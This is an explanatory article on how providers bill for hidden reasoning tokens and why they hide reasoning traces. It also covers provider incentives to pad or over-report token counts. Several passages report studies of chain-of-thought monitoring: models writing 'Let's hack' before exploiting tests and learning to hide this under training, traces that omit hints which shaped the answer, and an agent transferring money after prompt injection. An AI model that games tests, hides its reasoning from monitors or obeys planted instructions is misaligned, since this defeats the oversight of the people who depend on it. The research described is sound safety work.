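# Billing for hidden reasoning tokens: provider incentives and reasoning transparency

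## How reasoning tokens are generated, counted and charged

Reasoning tokens are the units of text that a language model generates to work out an answer before giving it. Most companies that sell access to such models charge the same rate for these tokens as for the answer, but show the buyer only a summary of them or nothing. Buyers therefore often pay mainly for text they never see, in a quantity that only the seller can measure.

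A token is a short string of characters, often a word or part of one. A tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens, and the model then generates its output one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. Every new token takes another pass through the model, so the cost of an output grows with its length. Providers therefore set prices per million tokens. They charge less for input tokens than for output tokens because a model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel.

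A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained, largely by rewarding correct outputs, to generate a long stretch of working before it answers. This working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can include false starts, checks and abandoned approaches. The model generates the trace and the answer in one continuous stream, with a marker where the trace ends, and a token costs about as much to generate in the trace as in the answer. That is a fair reason to charge the same price for both, but not to hide the trace, which providers do for separate reasons.

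### From prompt to invoice

Suppose a developer sends a problem to a reasoning model through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program calls another). The request names a model and may carry an effort setting, which steers how much the model reasons, and a cap on the length of the output. The provider's server counts the tokens of the prompt. The model generates the trace and then the answer, and if the task involves tools such as web search, further stretches of reasoning can fall between the tool calls. The server then strips out the trace, in some services passes it to a second model for summarising, and returns the answer with a usage record, a small block of numbers giving the tokens of each kind. The invoice multiplies those numbers by the list price:

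bill = (input price × input tokens) + output price × (reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

OpenAI's rate card for enterprise customers gives the same sum with an added term for cached input (prompt text the server has processed recently), which is charged at a discounted rate. It has no separate term for reasoning, which is charged as output. OpenAI also counts some invisible formatting tokens as output, so the output total can be slightly higher than the reasoning and answer tokens combined.

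A real call makes the proportions clearer. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, reproduce the usage record for a word problem about a ship, which they sent to OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini. The record gives 130 input tokens and 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning and 326 were the answer. At the September 2026 rates in OpenAI's *Pricing*, $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, the call costs this much:

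| Part | Tokens | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 130 | $1.10 | $0.000143 |
| Reasoning | 2,624 | $4.40 | $0.011546 |
| Answer | 326 | $4.40 | $0.001434 |
| Total | 3,080 | | $0.013123 |

So the developer pays about 1.3 cents, and 88% of that is for text the developer never receives. Without the reasoning tokens the bill would have been about 0.16 cents, but the answer might have been wrong, which is why developers pay for reasoning. The price tracker ModelIndex lists OpenAI's newest large model at $8 and $40 per million tokens (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). At those rates the same token counts would cost about 12 cents, though a different model would not generate the same counts.

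The share of hidden tokens is often higher than in the ship problem. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, measured about 25 reasoning tokens for every answer token in o4-mini and o3, 39 in o1 and 46 in o3-mini. Even at the lowest of these ratios, 96% of the output tokens are hidden.

### What each provider charges for, reports and returns

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all apply this rule as of late 2026. OpenAI states it in its guide to reasoning models, Anthropic in *Thinking*, and Google in its guide to Gemini's thinking features. According to its 2025 API documentation, DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the openly released reasoning model R1, charged on the same basis but also returned the reasoning trace.

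| Provider | Reasoning tokens charged as | Field that reports them | Text returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Output | `reasoning_tokens`, under `output_tokens_details` | No trace; a summary if the request asks for one |
| Anthropic | Output | `thinking_tokens`, under `output_tokens_details` | No trace; a summary, which newer models omit unless the request asks for it |
| Google | Output, added to the answer tokens | `thoughtsTokenCount` | No trace; a summary if the request asks for one |
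| DeepSeek (2025) | Output | `reasoning_tokens`, under `completion_tokens_details` | The full trace, in `reasoning_content` |

Similar-looking token fields count different things depending on the provider. OpenAI and Anthropic include reasoning in the figure they label output tokens, while Google reports answer and thinking tokens in separate fields that the buyer has to add together. A developer who multiplies the output price by the "output" figure will calculate the right charge for OpenAI or Anthropic but underestimate the charge for Google.

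Anthropic charges for the full reasoning trace whether the buyer receives a summary or an empty field, and it does not charge for writing the summary. In the sample record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of the 348 output tokens were used for reasoning. A count based on the visible text would therefore be far from the billed figure, and Anthropic warns customers that the two will not match.

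Developers can also pay for the same trace more than once. On Anthropic's newer models, reasoning from earlier turns stays in the conversation by default, and Anthropic charges for it again as input each time the conversation continues. Google returns an encrypted form of the trace, called a "thought signature", which adds to the input charge when the developer sends it back. Input is cheaper than output, but these charges can add up over the many turns of a long session.

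Buyers can still limit what a request costs, because OpenAI and Anthropic both let them set a hard cap on output tokens, including reasoning tokens. An effort setting only influences how many the model uses. The most a request can cost is the input charge plus the output price times the cap. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when a developer starts out, which at $40 per million means a maximum output charge of $1 per request. With a tight cap, the model may run out of tokens while still reasoning, and the buyer then pays for the input and the reasoning but gets no visible reply.

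DeepSeek returned the whole reasoning trace, so a buyer could recount its tokens with DeepSeek's published tokeniser. Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can recount the answer, but for the reasoning, which is the larger part of the bill, they have only the provider's count. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Reasoning tokens hidden price question* complained that the token count on the company's usage page covered only input, and advised developers to log the usage record of every call themselves.

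### Why the form of payment matters

Take a provider that charges a price *p* for each output token and spends *c* on generating it. Leaving the input aside, a request that produces *T* tokens earns the provider

metered margin = (*p* − *c*) × *T*

As long as the price exceeds the cost, this rises with every extra token. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee *F* and uses *T* tokens over the month leaves the provider with

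flat-fee margin = *F* − *c* × *T*

and this falls with every extra token. With invented figures: let the price be $40 per million tokens, the cost $10 per million and the fee $20, and let a customer make 300 requests a month at 3,000 tokens each. The provider earns $27 from that customer on a meter and $11 on a subscription. If the reasoning doubles in length, the metered customer brings in $54 and the subscriber $2. The same model, doing the same work, gives its owner a reason to lengthen the reasoning of one customer and to shorten that of the other.

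Many providers sell both at a flat fee and by the token, and customers can move from one to the other. OpenAI's enterprise rate card replaced charges per ChatGPT message with charges per token for the customers it covers. A price per message works like a small flat fee, so longer reasoning used to reduce OpenAI's margin on each message from these customers, whereas it now increases that margin.

The weakness of both formulas is that they hold the number of requests fixed. Buyers who find a model slow and expensive can leave. A provider whose machines are already full gains nothing by lengthening one customer's reasoning if the extra tokens displace another customer's at the same price. Subscriptions usually have usage limits, which restrict how far the flat-fee margin can fall and shift part of the burden of long reasoning to subscribers, who get fewer answers before reaching the limit. OpenAI's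 marketing reflects some of this pressure and suggests that the company cares about more than the metered margin on each request. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, advertised better results from fewer output tokens, presenting this to subscribers as more work within their limits and to businesses and developers as lower cost.

### Moral hazard, credence goods and four different problems

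Moral hazard arises when one party can profit from actions that the other cannot observe. The standard example is an insured driver who takes less care because the insurer cannot watch. With hidden reasoning, the provider chooses how the model reasons and reports how much it reasoned, and the buyer cannot see the reasoning to check either.

Hidden reasoning fits the definition of a credence good well. This is a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, how much of it was needed or supplied. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can see that the car runs again but still does not know whether it needed the new part. Similarly, a developer can confirm that the ship problem has the right solution without knowing whether it took 2,624 tokens, or whether 500 would have been enough. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer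 sorted the ways a seller of such a service can cheat. The seller can do more than the customer needs (overtreatment), do too little (undertreatment), or charge for work that nobody did (overcharging).

Dulleck and Kerschbamer also identified conditions that keep sellers honest. A seller cannot overcharge if the customer can verify which service was performed, and has no incentive to undertreat if liable for an inadequate result. Equal markups prevent overtreatment, because a seller who earns the same markup on a large repair as on a small one has no reason to recommend the wrong one. Metered reasoning does not meet this last condition, since the markup in dollars grows with the length of the trace. Charging a fixed fee per request, plus tokens at cost, would come closer to meeting it.

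Their categories carry over to reasoning tokens with one addition, because a model can do too much work without anybody having meant it to.

Over-reporting, which Sun and colleagues call naive inflation, is billing for more tokens than the model generated. It is the provider's most lucrative option per token, because a token that was never generated costs nothing and still brings in the full price *p*. A buyer who receives no trace can hardly detect it. Response time gives a rough upper bound on the token count, because hardware limits how fast a model can generate tokens, but speeds vary with load. A cap on output limits the overcharge but does not reveal it. Wang and colleagues propose estimating the hidden token count from the prompt and the answer.

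Padding is deliberately making the model generate extra tokens, or inserting them, to raise the bill. The token count is still correct, so even a perfect audit of the count would not detect the padding. Sun and colleagues call this adaptive inflation. Their examples include repeated steps, filler text, and an instruction slipped into the prompt telling the model to think in as many steps as it can. Each padded token earns *p* − *c*, less than an invented one. They point out that padding remains possible even if the provider publishes the trace. A reader might notice that the trace repeats itself, but couldn't tell from the text alone whether the repetition was intentional.

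Overthinking is reasoning that the model actually carried out but that continued after it stopped improving the answer. Training can produce it even when the provider has no intention of raising charges. On a single request it looks the same as padding, and on a metered plan it earns the provider as much, which gives the provider a weak incentive not to fix it. It is also the problem that buyers can most easily detect. They can run a sample of their own tasks at several effort settings and check whether the longer runs score better. Anthropic recommends a similar comparison to customers who steer the model's thinking through prompts. Such a comparison can show that tokens were wasted, but not why.

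Under-provision is the opposite practice, in which the provider gives less reasoning than the buyer paid for or was led to expect. Under the flat-fee formula, the provider gains from this because each token it doesn't generate saves it *c*. When the provider charges by the token and reports counts honestly, under-provision usually loses it money, because fewer tokens mean a smaller bill. A buyer may notice worse answers, and a metered buyer may also notice lower reported counts. But the number of reasoning tokens varies between runs of the same prompt, so it takes many requests to distinguish a cut from normal variation. Even if a buyer detects a cut, the provider may not have promised a specific amount of reasoning. Anthropic, for example, describes its effort setting as soft guidance that guarantees no particular number of tokens.

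A provider could also run a cheaper model than the one it sold. Sun and colleagues call this quality downgrade, and combine it with inflated counts in one formula for the provider's extra profit: what the provider bills for the reported quantity at the nominal quality, minus what it spends on the true quantity at the degraded quality. They argue from providers' incentives and buyers' inability to see what they are being served, and do not accuse any provider of doing this.

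### A count that is missing and a count that is false

Complaints about reasoning charges often combine several of these problems. In *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, the developer Geoffroy van der Straeten described asking a Gemini model to transcribe one image of a page. He expected to pay about $0.001, but his account showed a charge of about $0.05. The usage record gave 1,107 tokens for the prompt, 1,193 for the answer and 4,598 in total, so 2,298 tokens were not listed under any heading.

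Van der Straeten suspected that the missing tokens were thinking tokens and that his software library, a version Google had already deprecated, had no field to display them. He was very probably right. If so, nobody had concealed the tokens from him in the sense that matters for fraud, because the total included them and he worked out their number by subtraction.

The 2,298 reasoning tokens do not explain the bill. Adding them to the 1,193 answer tokens roughly triples the output, but the charge was about fifty times what the user expected. His estimate looks too low, since $0.001 for 1,193 answer tokens implies an output price below $0.84 per million. The charge also looks high, since $0.05 for all 3,491 output tokens implies about $14 per million. A balance that updates late or includes other calls could account for part of the gap. Another forum member asked for his project number, and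 there is no explanation in the thread after that.

The same post contains a likely case of overthinking. Van der Straeten measured a character error rate 18 points higher with thinking than without it, as the model added formatting codes and text that was not on the page. He tried setting the thinking budget to zero, but it had no effect. According to Google's guide, thinking cannot be switched off completely for this model, so he had to pay for reasoning that made his transcriptions worse.

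Subtracting the prompt and answer tokens from the total gives the number of thinking tokens only if the total includes them. In *Batch Prediction*, a post on another Google forum, a developer described 25 results from the model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each carried the encrypted signature that accompanies a reasoning trace, but none reported any thinking tokens. In the sample record, the prompt took 967 tokens and the answer 126, and the reported total was their sum, 1,093, so it left out the thinking tokens too. The developer could no longer enforce a spending limit. An older Gemini model in the same pipeline reported its 641 thinking tokens normally.

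Even here the buyer can see that something is missing, and can compare the usage records with the invoice. If Google charged for only 1,093 tokens, the reasoning was free. If it charged for more, the invoice doesn't match the usage records and the buyer has grounds for a query. These checks wouldn't reveal a false count. The provider would fill in every field, the parts would add up to the total, and the total would match the invoice. Subtracting the other tokens from the total would give the provider's false number again.

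## Why OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1

Before o1, OpenAI's models returned every token they generated, so customers could check the output count on any bill. That ended on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In *Reasoning models*, its developer guide for the pair, OpenAI set out the rule it still follows, which is to hide the reasoning but charge for it as output. A request might use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI also had to add a new setting for capping output, because some developers' programs relied on the old cap matching the number of tokens they received.

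ChatGPT users saw a summary of the trace, written by a model, while developers, who paid by the token, saw nothing. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), showed o1-preview's chain of thought for a few problems OpenAI had chosen, but customers could not see it for their own requests.

In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had decided to hide the trace after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. It explained only the monitoring at any length. If the trace is readable and reflects how the model reaches its answers, the company can search it for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. OpenAI argued that for this to work, it must not train the trace to comply with company policy or to please users. But a trace without that training may contain things the company does not want users to see, so it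 chose not to show them the trace. OpenAI conceded that this had disadvantages, and said it was partly making up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in the answer.

Some users tried to extract the reasoning trace anyway, and OpenAI emailed them warnings. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* ("Strawberry" was o1's code name), the emails accused ChatGPT users of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and threatened to cut off their access to the model. Some recipients thought the phrase "reasoning trace" had triggered the warning, while others thought the word "reasoning" alone had. These guesses, posted on social media, are weak evidence of what OpenAI's filters looked for. The emails are better evidence that OpenAI wanted to protect the trace and wasn't hiding it only because users would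 find it unpolished and boring.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the fuller summary

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed its whole trace. OpenAI's executives took questions on Reddit around the time they launched their next small reasoning model, o3-mini, and a user asked whether they would show all the thinking tokens. According to the blog of VIVE, a headset maker, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised a much more helpful and detailed version soon, with "credit to r1 for updating us".

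The new version arrived in early February with a longer summary, but the trace itself stayed hidden. An OpenAI representative told Jackson that the raw trace was hard to understand, and that a further processing step would simplify it, remove unsafe material and translate it into the user's language (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*).

User experience is the weakest of the reasons OpenAI gave for hiding the reasoning. Traces can be long and confusing, which is a reason to show a summary first and keep the full text a click away. It hardly applies to a developer who wants to know why a prompt failed. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the earlier, thinner summaries had made it difficult for developers to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts. People at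 OpenAI also knew that the trace could impress. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, recalled in a post reproduced in Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) that watching it live was usually the "aha" moment for people the company briefed before o1-preview came out.

Altman credited a competitor's product for the change, and OpenAI did not announce any new finding about monitoring or safety alongside it. This suggests that competition affected how much OpenAI showed, at least to some extent. OpenAI still withheld the raw trace, as one would expect if either distillation or monitoring was a real concern.

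For the bill, the longer summary made no difference, since a buyer still could not recount the trace from it.

### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A language model learns by predicting each next token of its training text. If that text contains only a hard problem and its answer, it leaves out the steps between them. A reasoning trace adds those steps, which give the student model hundreds or thousands more tokens to predict, including the places where the teacher model abandons a bad approach and tries another.

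Useful reasoning is also expensive to find. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reinforcement learning (training by reward) as in effect a search for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. A competitor who copies the traces gets the results of that search without paying for it. Copying only the answers yields about a fortieth of o1's output, by Sun and colleagues' measurements.

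Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, wrote in the Reddit session that showing the full chain of thought "leads to competitive distillation", though he knew that power users wanted it. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, had already interpreted "competitive advantage" as a concern about distillation on the day o1 launched. OpenAI's terms of service were evidently not enough to prevent distillation. Discussing the session in *o3-mini Early Days*, Zvi Mowshowitz joked that the trouble was people who kept breaking the terms.

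Concern about distillation has grown since. In *Why Hiding Chain-of-Thought Alone Doesn't Stop Distillation Attacks*, Smirnov (2026) called it a primary security threat to model providers and reported that the US government had coordinated federal agencies on it. The title also points to an obvious objection to OpenAI's policy, which is that competitors can still train on o1's answers. OpenAI had taught the model to include the useful ideas from its hidden trace in those answers, and the summaries reveal still more. *What Is Reasoning* notes that in August 2026, researchers reported that they could extract hidden traces from closed models.

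Hiding reasoning traces can be worthwhile even if some leak, because it makes copying slower and more expensive. But anyone who just wants traces to train on can get them from R1 or another open model, so hiding o1's traces protected only whatever advantage o1 had over the open models. That advantage is still worth a lot of money to a company selling the better model, so I would not expect a provider in this position to publish its traces voluntarily, whatever it thought about monitoring.

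### Leaving the trace untrained

Researchers call the extent to which a reader of the trace can detect what a model is doing and why its monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes the fullest case for protecting it. The paper argues that on a hard enough problem, a model of the current design has to write out its intermediate steps because the text serves as its working memory. Training normally rewards the final answer and ignores the trace, so nothing pushes the model to keep incriminating material out of it. Models that exploit a flaw in a test often write something like "Let's hack" in the trace first.

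If a developer penalises traces that contain such phrases, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The penalty depends only on the text, so training rewards both equally. If the model learns to leave out the words, it will still cheat, but the developer will no longer see the warning in the trace.

Korbak and colleagues base much of this on Baker and colleagues (2025), who prompted a less capable language model to read reasoning traces and flag misbehaviour. They cite it as evidence that a monitor that reads the trace can catch more misbehaviour than one that sees only the model's actions, and that training directly on the trace might make it a less faithful record of how the model decides. OpenAI's monitorability study later supported the first point on a larger scale. Across 24 test environments, monitors that read the trace did better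 in almost every setting than those that saw only actions and answers.

Newer evidence on the second point suggests that training can make models harder to monitor even when it doesn't target bad behaviour. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports this effect in models trained on mathematical reasoning that another model had rewritten in the style of various personas. Nobody had told the models to hide anything or trained them to evade a monitor. Explicit instructions to hide made the problem worse. Monitoring held up better when the concealed task needed a lot of reasoning, which fits the working-memory argument. These models were built to study the problem, so the result shows that restyling a trace can make monitoring harder, but not how much a commercial provider's training does so.

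Commercial providers have since trained on traces by accident. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had graded the traces of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during some training runs. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Traces therefore seem to remain monitorable after a small amount of such training. OpenAI still expects that enough of this training would degrade them, and it kept its policy of avoiding it.

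In its o1 announcement, OpenAI ruled out training policy compliance onto the chain of thought, but also praised integrating its policies into the chain of thought as a way to teach the model values. A reader commenting on the newsletter Hyperdimensional could not see how both were true. OpenAI may have taught the model to reason about its rules without rewarding chains of thought for looking obedient, but the announcement does not explain this.

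The monitoring argument can conflict with buyers' wish for shorter reasoning. Korbak and colleagues list training a model to keep its trace short among the pressures that could make the trace less faithful, since the model may stop writing down steps that matter. OpenAI found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A provider may therefore have a real safety reason not to shorten its traces, but it also earns more from longer traces on a metered plan. An outsider would find it hard to tell which reason led to the provider's decision.

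### Whether monitoring requires secrecy

A company can show customers a reasoning trace and still leave it out of every reward calculation, so OpenAI's argument against training on the trace does not by itself justify hiding it.

The missing step is that if customers can read the reasoning trace, some will publish its worst passages, and the company will then be tempted to train the trace to look respectable. Korbak and colleagues note that visible traces would let users spot and report problems, but that legal and reputational worries could push developers into this kind of training, which breaks monitoring. They don't recommend either showing or hiding traces, which is notable because the paper has several OpenAI authors and was published while OpenAI was hiding its traces.

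Hiding reasoning traces can reduce the temptation to train on them, but it doesn't prevent accidental training. OpenAI accidentally graded traces while hiding them, and Anthropic also graded traces by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three models before anyone noticed. Careful engineering would have prevented these errors, and hiding the text from customers did nothing to help.

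A provider can reduce the pressure to train the reasoning trace without hiding all of it. OpenAI's February 2025 update filtered unsafe passages from the displayed version and left the trace itself unchanged. A provider could do the same with a nearly complete copy, or offer the raw text only to developers who ask for it and accept that it may be unpleasant. Neither option would remove the pressure entirely, since a developer could still post a screenshot. But the monitoring argument supports leaving the trace untrained much more strongly than it supports hiding it from the person who pays for it. Distillation is the better argument for hiding the trace, because the harm comes directly from someone having the text.

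Because the trace is hidden, outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI's account of how monitorable it is. In its 2025 study, OpenAI compared its models with three from other developers that gave access to their full traces, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Outside researchers could not run the same comparison on OpenAI's models through the ordinary API.

### The buyer's lost check and the question of motive

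On launch day, Willison complained that OpenAI billed him for tokens he couldn't see, mainly because he wanted to understand how the model had handled his prompt. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focus on the bill instead. They accept that providers have strong reasons for secrecy, and add two that OpenAI did not give in 2024: attackers can use a reasoning trace to get around safety measures, and its intermediate steps may leak private information. But they argue that this secrecy makes an audit necessary while removing the evidence an auditor would need.

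OpenAI's promise to carry useful ideas over into the answer may give the buyer the content of the reasoning, but it doesn't reveal how many tokens the reasoning used. Asking the model what it did is also a poor substitute for seeing the reasoning. When OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, a monitor given only the new answers got less information than one also given the new reasoning. Even the full text would leave some room for dispute over the token count, because the same string can be split into tokens in more than one way, but it would at least rule out a bill for thousands of tokens that did not correspond to any text.

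OpenAI's conduct offers little support for the idea that it hid the reasoning trace in order to charge more. It documented the charge from the first day and reported the number of reasoning tokens in every usage record. It could have charged for these tokens while showing them, as DeepSeek did. It also hid the trace from ChatGPT subscribers, who paid a flat fee, so longer reasoning raised OpenAI's costs but not its revenue. OpenAI did not mention billing among the reasons it gave in 2024 and 2025, though a company with such a motive would be unlikely to disclose it.

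OpenAI gave subscribers summaries of o1's reasoning but gave none to developers, who paid by the token. This lends some support to a billing motive, but a desire to prevent distillation would also explain it, because competitors could most easily collect traces in bulk through the API. Even if OpenAI hid the traces solely to stop competitors from copying them, a provider that hides traces could bill more by inflating token counts, padding the reasoning, or charging for waste that customers would have objected to if they had seen it.

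## What the reasoning summaries of Gemini and Claude show

Google and Anthropic showed customers full reasoning traces for a time, but both replaced them with summaries in May 2025. OpenAI never gave customers the reasoning traces of their own requests.

### Google's change and the developers' objections

Developers could read the "raw thoughts" of Gemini 2.5 in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, until Google replaced them with summaries on the day of its annual conference. Complaints soon filled a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Massive Regression*.

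Most of the complaints were about debugging. Developers had used the raw thoughts to find where the model misread a prompt, and one wrote that the mistake was often visible within a paragraph, as the model broke down the request. Others missed the candour of the raw thoughts, which might describe the user as plainly wrong even when the answer that followed was polite and encouraging. One developer now found DeepSeek's R1 more valuable than Gemini. Another pointed out that nobody could verify the billed token count any more.

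Google's first reply asked developers what they used raw thoughts for, which irritated some of them further. Logan Kilpatrick, whom VentureBeat identifies as a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, gave a fuller reply in *Massive Regression*. Some users believed the change had made Gemini's answers worse. Kilpatrick called the summary "purely cosmetic", because the model still reasoned with its full thoughts, though he accepted that the latest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had got worse at certain tasks. He defended summaries in the Gemini app, where very few people read the thoughts. He largely conceded the case for giving developers raw thoughts, writing that Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio and that they might become a critical requirement as models do more of their work while reasoning.

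Kilpatrick also mentioned that the API had not returned raw thoughts for months. Even before the conference, then, developers who paid by the token could not check their bills against the raw thoughts. They now received a summary instead of nothing. The thoughts in AI Studio could give them an idea of the length of Gemini's traces, but could not confirm the charge for a particular API call, because two runs of the same prompt differ.

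Google's staff admitted elsewhere in *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging. They said a product team had to weigh many pros and cons in making the decision, and promised early notice of future changes. Kilpatrick did not mention distillation in his reply, though one commenter took it to be the real reason for the decision. According to Google's current guide, the API still outputs only the summary.

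### Anthropic's gradual withdrawal

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, returned its full thinking. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May, it began returning a summary instead, with the aim of "preventing misuse". Misuse here could include distillation as well as people searching traces for dangerous information.

The first few lines of these early summaries were more detailed than the rest, which Anthropic describes as particularly helpful for improving prompts. This fits the developer's remark about Gemini, since a model works out what the user wants at the start of a trace. Summaries from newer models no longer have the detailed opening. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, Anthropic also returns an empty field unless the request asks for a summary. Anthropic says this is faster because the server can skip sending the thinking and start on the answer sooner. In spring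 2026, it also removed the summaries from the display of its coding tool, Claude Code.

A developer who asks a newer Claude model to write out its internal reasoning in its answer may get a refusal, which Anthropic categorizes as "reasoning_extraction".

### How a provider makes a summary

Claude generates a reasoning trace, and a different model condenses it as it arrives, so the server can send parts of the summary before the reasoning is finished. A poor summary can't make the answer worse because Claude never receives it.

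Anthropic also returns an encrypted copy of the full trace, which the buyer cannot read. In a longer conversation, the buyer's program sends this copy back, and the server decrypts it so that Claude can continue from its original reasoning.

Anthropic condenses even the short progress notes that several newer Claude models write for the user between tool calls. The buyer receives a summary of each note, usually a sentence or two, but pays for the note's original length.

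Gemini can also send its summaries in parts while it works. Google charges for the raw thoughts, and any thinking budget a buyer sets also applies to them. Google says this is because the model has to generate full thoughts to create a summary. This explanation is slightly odd, because the model generates the thoughts to reach the answer, and Google charges for them whether or not anyone requests the summary.

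### Checking the bill from a summary

A buyer might want the trace in order to check the bill, debug a wrong answer or judge whether the model behaved well. For the bill, a summary is close to useless, as an example with invented prices and token counts shows. Suppose a model generates a trace of 3,000 tokens and an answer of 400, and the provider charges $25 per million output tokens:

| Text | Tokens | Charge | Does the buyer receive it? |
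|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 3,000 | $0.075 | No |
| Reasoning summary | 600 | None | Yes |
| Answer | 400 | $0.010 | Yes |

The buyer receives 1,000 tokens of text, which would cost 2.5 cents at the output price, and pays 8.5 cents.

Multiplying a summary's length by a typical ratio gives only a rough estimate of the trace's length, because a summariser does not shorten every trace equally. The example uses a ratio of five, which is roughly what *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports for Claude models on competitive programming problems. If the summariser had cut this trace to a third, the 600-token summary would imply a trace of 1,800 tokens, and if it had cut it to a tenth, 6,000. The output charge could then be anywhere from 5.5 to 16 cents. A provider could report 4,000 tokens instead of 3,000, and the summary would be consistent with either figure.

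Collecting thousands of summaries to learn the usual ratio would not solve this, because the buyer would have to calculate the ratio from the provider's own token counts. If the provider overstated every count by a fifth, the buyer would get a ratio of six when the true ratio was five, and would have no reason to doubt it.

Summaries are even worse at revealing padding. A good summariser leaves out repetition, so a trace that solves a problem four times may produce nearly the same summary as one that solves it once. In Anthropic's documentation, the summary for a sample request to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is a few lines of arithmetic. The trace might have been about that long, or Claude might have repeated the calculation several times.

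### Debugging a wrong answer

Summaries are more useful for debugging, because the buyer does not need every word to see what went wrong. Google advises developers to read the thought summary when Gemini gives an unexpected answer, to see how the model broke down the task. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that checks the steps of a model's reasoning and traces how they depend on each other. According to the paper, the tool still works on a summary with dozens of steps, though in less detail than on a raw trace.

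A summary's usefulness depends on the size of the mistake. Suppose a developer asks for a sales report in euros, and early in its trace the model treats dollar figures as euros. If the summary includes that step, the developer can fix the prompt in a minute. If it includes only adding up the sales and building a table, the developer has to vary the prompt and run it again, paying for new reasoning each time. One developer in the Gemini thread complained of this kind of loop and thought it used far more tokens than before.

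### Judging whether the model behaved well

Safety researchers have found traces most valuable as evidence of how models behave. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a model that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". This points to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read. A summary that included only the transfer would omit the reason for it, which the buyer needs to know.

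The provider also decides what the summary contains. OpenAI said in 2025 that it removed unsafe material from its summaries, and Anthropic can return parts of the reasoning only in encrypted form for safety reasons. Such filtering may be sensible, but passages about harmful actions are among those a buyer would most want to see.

The answer is usually an even poorer guide to what influenced the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an openly released model. In 55.4% of cases the model mentioned the hint in its trace but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. A good summary could therefore show a buyer things that the answer leaves out, but even the full trace would omit some influences.

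### Experiments on what traces leave out

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints added to the prompt. If a hint changed a model's answer, it had evidently influenced the model, so the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

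Unfaithful traces also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a buyer who pays by the token may pay more without getting a fuller account of the model's reasoning.

Young extended the experiment to 12 openly released models. Each answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs. The hints included users' opinions and pointers to information the model should not have used. The share of influenced answers whose trace mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. Low faithfulness is therefore not inevitable in a reasoning model, but small differences between these models' rates mean little because three ways of classifying the same traces gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

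These tests probably understate how useful traces are for judging conduct. A model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing about it, whereas a long, difficult piece of misconduct may require written steps. Results also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. On the other hand, hint tests detect only one type of unfaithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists two others: text that helps the model compute without describing the computation, and messages hidden in the choice of words.

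### Whether models can control their traces

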